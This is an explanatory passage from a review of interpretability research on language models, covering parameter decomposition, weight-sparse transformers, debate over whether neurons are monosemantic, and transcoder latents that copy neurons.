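All these methods train a second network to imitate or describe the first. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into pieces, so that each input needs only a few. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an early form in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that this form needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and introduces a version that could handle slightly larger models.

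*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a whole language model. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices of the form uvᵀ, plus a small remainder. Given an activation x, each of these matrices computes v · x and multiplies u by the result. The unit is therefore one read along v and one write along u, within the model's own weights.

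For each token, a helper network estimates how necessary each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps the number of necessary pieces low. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unnecessary ones are removed in any combination, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and ones found by an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most.

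In the postage network, the final step is a single piece that computes 2 × weight + distance. It can't be split into separate pieces for books, plants and bicycles, with only one marked as necessary for each parcel. The bicycle piece would have to contribute nothing on books or plants, because otherwise leaving it switched on would change their prices. In two dimensions, the only piece that contributes nothing on both (1, 3) and (3, 3) is zero, which can't price a bicycle.

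The test model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of live transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. This is good evidence that the pieces don't suffer from feature splitting, at least in this model.

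Parameter decomposition also covers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece and a key piece that, in several heads at once, interact most strongly when two tokens are close together. Of the query pieces they removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns leaves out this kind of computation.

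With every piece switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. The reconstruction was far from exact when each piece was scaled by its estimated necessity. The loss was then 2.99, a level the original had reached with about 9% of its training compute. For OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, the equivalent figure was about 10%, but that SAE replaced one layer, while Bushnaq and colleagues replaced 24 matrices in a much smaller model.

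The adversarial requirement is only partly met. The researchers compared the altered model's predictions with the original's using KL divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Altering some set of supposedly unnecessary pieces can therefore still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

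The requirement also makes explanations larger. For a prompt in which the model should close an angle bracket, pruning without an adversary left a graph of 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly. That graph failed completely once an adversary could partly reactivate the discarded pieces. A graph that withstood the adversary on a shorter version of the prompt had 162 pieces. *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says this casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find. Small attribution graphs deserve similar caution, although their builders test selected nodes in the original model.

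### How far parameter decomposition has scaled

The largest model that parameter decomposition has been applied to is Qwen3 8B, and only to one of its weight matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) did this in *Weights Read and Write Features* with a method called ASPD. It trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and splits the matrix into pieces, each of which is active exactly when its matching dictionary latent fires. The active pieces must together reproduce the matrix's output, so training doesn't have to rely on changes in the model's final output.

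Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activate one piece and one that activates a different piece. The model had to pick the odd one out, and guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
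| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The adversarial method performed at or near chance on the two larger models. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison and may not have found the adversarial method's best settings, but nobody has yet shown it working on models this large.

ASPD lacks the adversarial method's ablation requirement, which was part of that method's appeal because it rules out the book, plant and bicycle pieces. Cao and colleagues left it out because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Dictionary latents determine when each piece is active, so ASPD probably inherits splitting and absorption too. The approaches also overlap, because a transcoder is mathematically a special case of Cao and colleagues' formulation.

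They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 pieces, and studied how the model completes sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Removing one query piece and one key piece strongly suppressed the attention pattern in a head that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name. Earlier work had identified the head, and they identified specific weights inside it.

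### Training a model to be readable

Another approach is to build a model whose computations are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

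The units are individual neurons and channels, and the nonzero weights that connect them. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block has one neuron that detects any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. A direction for "inside a double-quoted string" might predict the right mark, but it wouldn't show these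 steps.

A second circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Nobody had used this behaviour to construct the explanation, and successful predictions of this kind are the strongest of the six levels of evidence that Shi and colleagues distinguish.

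*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, but this was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Some units in the circuits are also still polysemantic on ordinary code.

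Understanding a readable model also doesn't show how any other model works. To study an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every block. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Training requires mixtures of the two models to predict text as the original does, which ties the latents to the original's computation more closely than reconstruction alone would. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model could still reach the same predictions through a different computation.

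## Were neurons a workable unit after all?

Most researchers considered the neurons of ordinary language models too polysemantic to study one by one. Gao and colleagues trained special models to get readable neurons for this reason, and it is also a main reason for training dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that this belief was largely mistaken, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had helped to spread the belief, first with work on image models and then by starting the 2023 OpenAI project that scored GPT-2's neurons.

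### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seem to have nothing in common. After looking again at images he had seen hundreds of times, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a single thing, a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

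The new description is more than a relabelling because it accounts for cases that "cats and cars" doesn't. But the neuron still responds to both, so anyone who used it to find cats would also find cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision to the essay on 30 October made clear that the neuron still responds to both.

Cammarata's larger claim is that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. If superposition were the cause, the things that share a neuron would be grouped mostly arbitrarily. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic,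 although each step makes sense.

Another example from the essay, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, is a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr", Base64 strings and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the strings, he found "pr" words, and the Bengali turned out to be connected to "pr" too.

Cammarata also withdraws evidence for superposition that he helped to publish. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This removes an influential example but doesn't affect the evidence from the toy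 models, where Elhage and colleagues could see every feature's direction.

His most striking result comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have been full of strange mixtures, but they were not.

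This is good evidence that poor architecture can make neurons hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, because an image classifier only sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories and may need far fewer features.

### Neuron poles

Cammarata's estimate for language models counts neuron poles instead of neurons. A ReLU neuron is never negative, but many recent language models use gated MLPs, whose neurons can be. A gated neuron takes two readings of its input, g and u, and multiplies them:

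activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron then pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. The positive and negative ends of the neuron's range are its two poles, and different text can activate each.

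Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose negative pole responds to mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its positive pole responds to phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern Sierra".

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that

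- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
- about 7% have two related jobs;
- 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion paper is supposed to give the details, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* described it as still to come. Until it appears, other researchers can't check how he chose the poles or judged what counts as one job.

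If each pole counts as a separate function, the share of whole neurons that are legible must also be lower than 90%. Even if a neuron counts as legible whenever both its poles are, only about 81% of neurons would qualify, assuming the poles are independent.

### Thresholds and weak activations

Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the depth of the layer, on what counts as one thing, and especially on how far down the range of activations one looks. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In the samples he examined more closely, he puts the share of non-arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% for strong activations, but these samples were small.

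Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of faults in the tools. The Titanic neuron also fired in contexts that looked unrelated, often because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata would rather not reduce legibility to a single score, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

Weak activations do seem to be a problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easy it is to distinguish the examples that activate different units in Gemma 3 4B. When they used only each unit's strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents. When they sampled from the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents' did. "One main job" may therefore describe a neuron fairly when it is most active but poorly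 across its full range of activations.

### Why 90% can't be compared with 1.7%

According to Cammarata, OpenAI's 2023 project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the interpretable share has risen.

| | 2023 project | 2026 audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
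| Unit | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | A description predicts the activations | The unit has one main job |
| Result | 1.7% | roughly 90% |

A neuron could pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose it fires mainly on legal language, but strongly on some contracts and weakly on others for unknown reasons. The description "legal language" would capture its main role but poorly predict how strongly it fires on individual tokens.

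A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Since the neurons haven't changed since 2023, the whole increase must come from better tools and a different criterion, but we can't tell from the sample how much each contributed.

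Work by Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce gives an idea of how much the tools matter. They described both poles of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each pole, one language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions, another predicted the activations from each, and the researchers kept the best. The choice of description made a large difference. For one neuron, four of the five descriptions they print scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while the fifth, based on the neuron firing on word fragments containing "ab", scored 0.86.

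On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for an expert who wrote descriptions by hand. But when the researchers replaced their specially trained scoring model with a general one, the same descriptions averaged 0.38, and the expert's averaged 0.34. Changing the scorer moved the averages by far more than changing who wrote the descriptions. (The average in the 2023 project was 0.15, on a different model and different text.)

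The 2023 scores therefore probably made neurons look worse than they were. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 strongest examples and only five random passages, which biased their scores in the opposite direction. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Neurons in combination

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

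Part of this disagreement is about what a definition is for. If "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron because one grew out of the other, knowing this helps explain how the network learned, but it doesn't help someone who sees the neuron fire and needs to know which of the two is present. Cammarata suggests treating such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, but this makes it harder for any neuron to count as polysemantic.

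Nanda also worries that partly understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Labelling the two neurons separately wouldn't reveal this. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a behaviour could depend on many more than two. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

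Cammarata argues that understanding accumulates. In the passages quoted by thezvi, he compares a network to a crossword, in which every solved clue limits the possible answers to its neighbours. He even expects that a whole network could be easier to understand than only the parts people care about. He thinks "deception", for example, may be a useful starting idea, but that the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour have a finer structure that researchers will have to discover by looking. He calls the most optimistic part of the argument highly speculative, and it is hard to judge until someone has mapped much more of a language model.

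### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also from Transluce, gives better evidence that neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit. The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They measured this preference by the difference between the two words' scores, estimated how much each neuron contributed to it, and kept the neurons that contributed most.

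They then ran two tests. In the first, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value. Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb is 4 units, and falls to 0 when every neuron is at its average. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. In the second test, they set the circuit's own neurons to their averages and left the rest alone. If a preference of 0.2 remains, the score is 0.2/4, or 0.05, and the circuit includes nearly all the neurons that matter for this preference. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second.

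About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both, averaged over four sentence patterns. Circuits built from SAE latents needed about the same number of latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because they used a noisy method for estimating contributions and because their "neuron" baseline was the output of the MLP block, after W₂ has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

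Arora and colleagues also examined a task that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoders, in which the model must identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as identifying the state, and steering them changed the answer. Neurons are the model's own parts, so a neuron circuit has the advantage of needing no error nodes for what a dictionary failed to reconstruct.

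But the neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. The method finds neurons whose activity affects the choice between "like" and "likes". A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and cooking recipes would pass both tests, since none of the sentences contains a recipe.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many latents that were near copies of single neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder row and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's corresponding directions. These copies would be surprising if neurons were the wrong unit, because a good dictionary should then learn something quite different from them.

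Copies were rare in early layers but common in later ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 transcoders, they made up 6% of the latents for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They accounted for a larger share of all activations, from 58% to 83%, because they fired more than ten times as often as other latents on average. A copy usually fired on only about a third of the tokens that activated its neuron, so it may be a cleaned-up version of the neuron's stronger activations.

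The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random seed within each pair. Their paper says in places that only the copies recur across seeds, but the counts support a weaker claim.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur with another seed | Of those, copies of neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
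| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

In the largest transcoder, slightly more than half of the recurring latents were not copies. Even so, over 90% of the copies there recurred, compared with about 1% of the other latents. JumpReLU transcoders, another type, also had a substantial number of recurring latents that weren't copies. The researchers did not study these further.

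They next compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output entry changes with a small change in each input entry. The cosine similarity between the two was low, at about 0.3. Using only the latents that copy neurons gave the same figure, while using only the others gave 0.05, so most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's local computation came from the copies.

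The copies also turned up in tasks that researchers had explained in other ways. Gemma has latents that fire at particular positions in a line of text, like the ones Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude. Seven of the eight clearest ones each followed a single neuron's activity. The neurons also divide the character count into overlapping ranges, so in Gemma at least, that division doesn't seem to be just an artefact of the dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the latents that copied a known set of arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94% to 31%.

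Neurons don't replace transcoders everywhere. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. When the unit was a transcoder latent, its strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, but when it was a neuron, this almost never happened. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons represented the colour more cleanly. The researchers aren't sure how far the model itself uses such combinations.

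The encoder's initialisation also matters. When its rows started at the neurons' directions, 92% ended up fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% when they started at random directions, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Dictionaries that resemble the neurons to very different degrees can apparently satisfy the training objective about equally well. The more persuasive result is that latents starting from random directions still match so many neurons.

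### Compressing a sparse network

These experiments show that neurons are more useful than many researchers had assumed, but they don't explain why some neurons are polysemantic. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested the superposition explanation, which is that neurons become polysemantic because a narrow layer has to pack in the features of a much wider and sparser one.

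A five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories had 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, but only the eight most active could contribute on any token. This made the neurons very easy to interpret. Using descriptions of 100 of them, a language model classified new examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained a smaller block, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one block, the teacher. The student had 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. It reproduced the teacher's outputs fairly well, with an error of about 8% on a normalised scale. To see where the teacher's features had ended up in the student, the researchers measured which student neurons were active when each teacher neuron fired, and the reverse.

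About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical teacher neuron, and a typical student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron combined teacher neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for words such as "again" after "together", and for time expressions after "upon". The student neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the teacher neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

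Compression can therefore produce neurons that mix apparently unrelated things, which Cammarata says is rare. But the student was trained to reproduce a fixed set of fine-grained features, not to predict text. A small network that learns directly from text can learn coarser concepts instead, as Cammarata's small versions of the image model InceptionV1 did. The experiment shows that superposition can cause polysemanticity, but not that it is the usual cause.

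Other results in the paper fit neither account neatly. An ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per block, trained directly on the stories, scored only 61% on the interpretability test. Giving it 8,192 neurons raised the score to just 67%, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. The neurons became readable because only eight could be active at once.

Teacher neurons that often fired together also tended to map to the same student neurons. This looks more like Cammarata's grouping of related things than like superposition, which works best when features that share neurons rarely occur together. However, the measurement itself produces some of this overlap. If two teacher neurons fire on many of the same tokens, averaging the student's activity over those tokens will give similar results for both.

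### Readable neurons and the residual stream

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the residual stream might not be readable one dimension at a time. It lacks the privileged basis that makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

An example with two ReLU neurons shows why the neuron axes are special. If the values entering the ReLU are (1, −1), the result is (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the computation. In the residual stream, by contrast, the neighbouring weights can undo a rotation, so a feature has no reason to lie along any particular axis.

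Arora and colleagues compared two baselines from the same MLP block: its neurons, before multiplication by W₂, and its output, after it. They attribute the hundredfold difference in circuit size to the neurons' privileged basis, which the output coordinates don't have.

The residual stream has too few dimensions to keep the neurons' output vectors apart. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in every layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so even one layer's neurons must write along overlapping directions. This limits how well neurons can serve as the missing list of directions, even though each one adds a known vector and one could describe the stream by listing the neurons that wrote to it.

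The red triangle problem then returns, because two neurons firing together can write the same vector as a third firing alone. A researcher who recorded the neurons can tell the cases apart, but the next layer can't, because it receives only the sum. Attention blocks and the token's starting vector, neither of which consists of MLP neurons, also add to the residual stream.

Neurons provide some information about the residual stream, because each one also reads from it. If a neuron responds only to legal language, the directions it reads must carry information about legal language, at least on the inputs where it fires. Readable neurons would therefore identify many useful directions. Those directions might not include the persona and emotion vectors, which researchers found by averaging the residual stream over whole answers or stories. Many neurons in many layers could each contribute a little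 to such a vector, and the words "sycophancy" or "desperation" might not appear in any of their labels.
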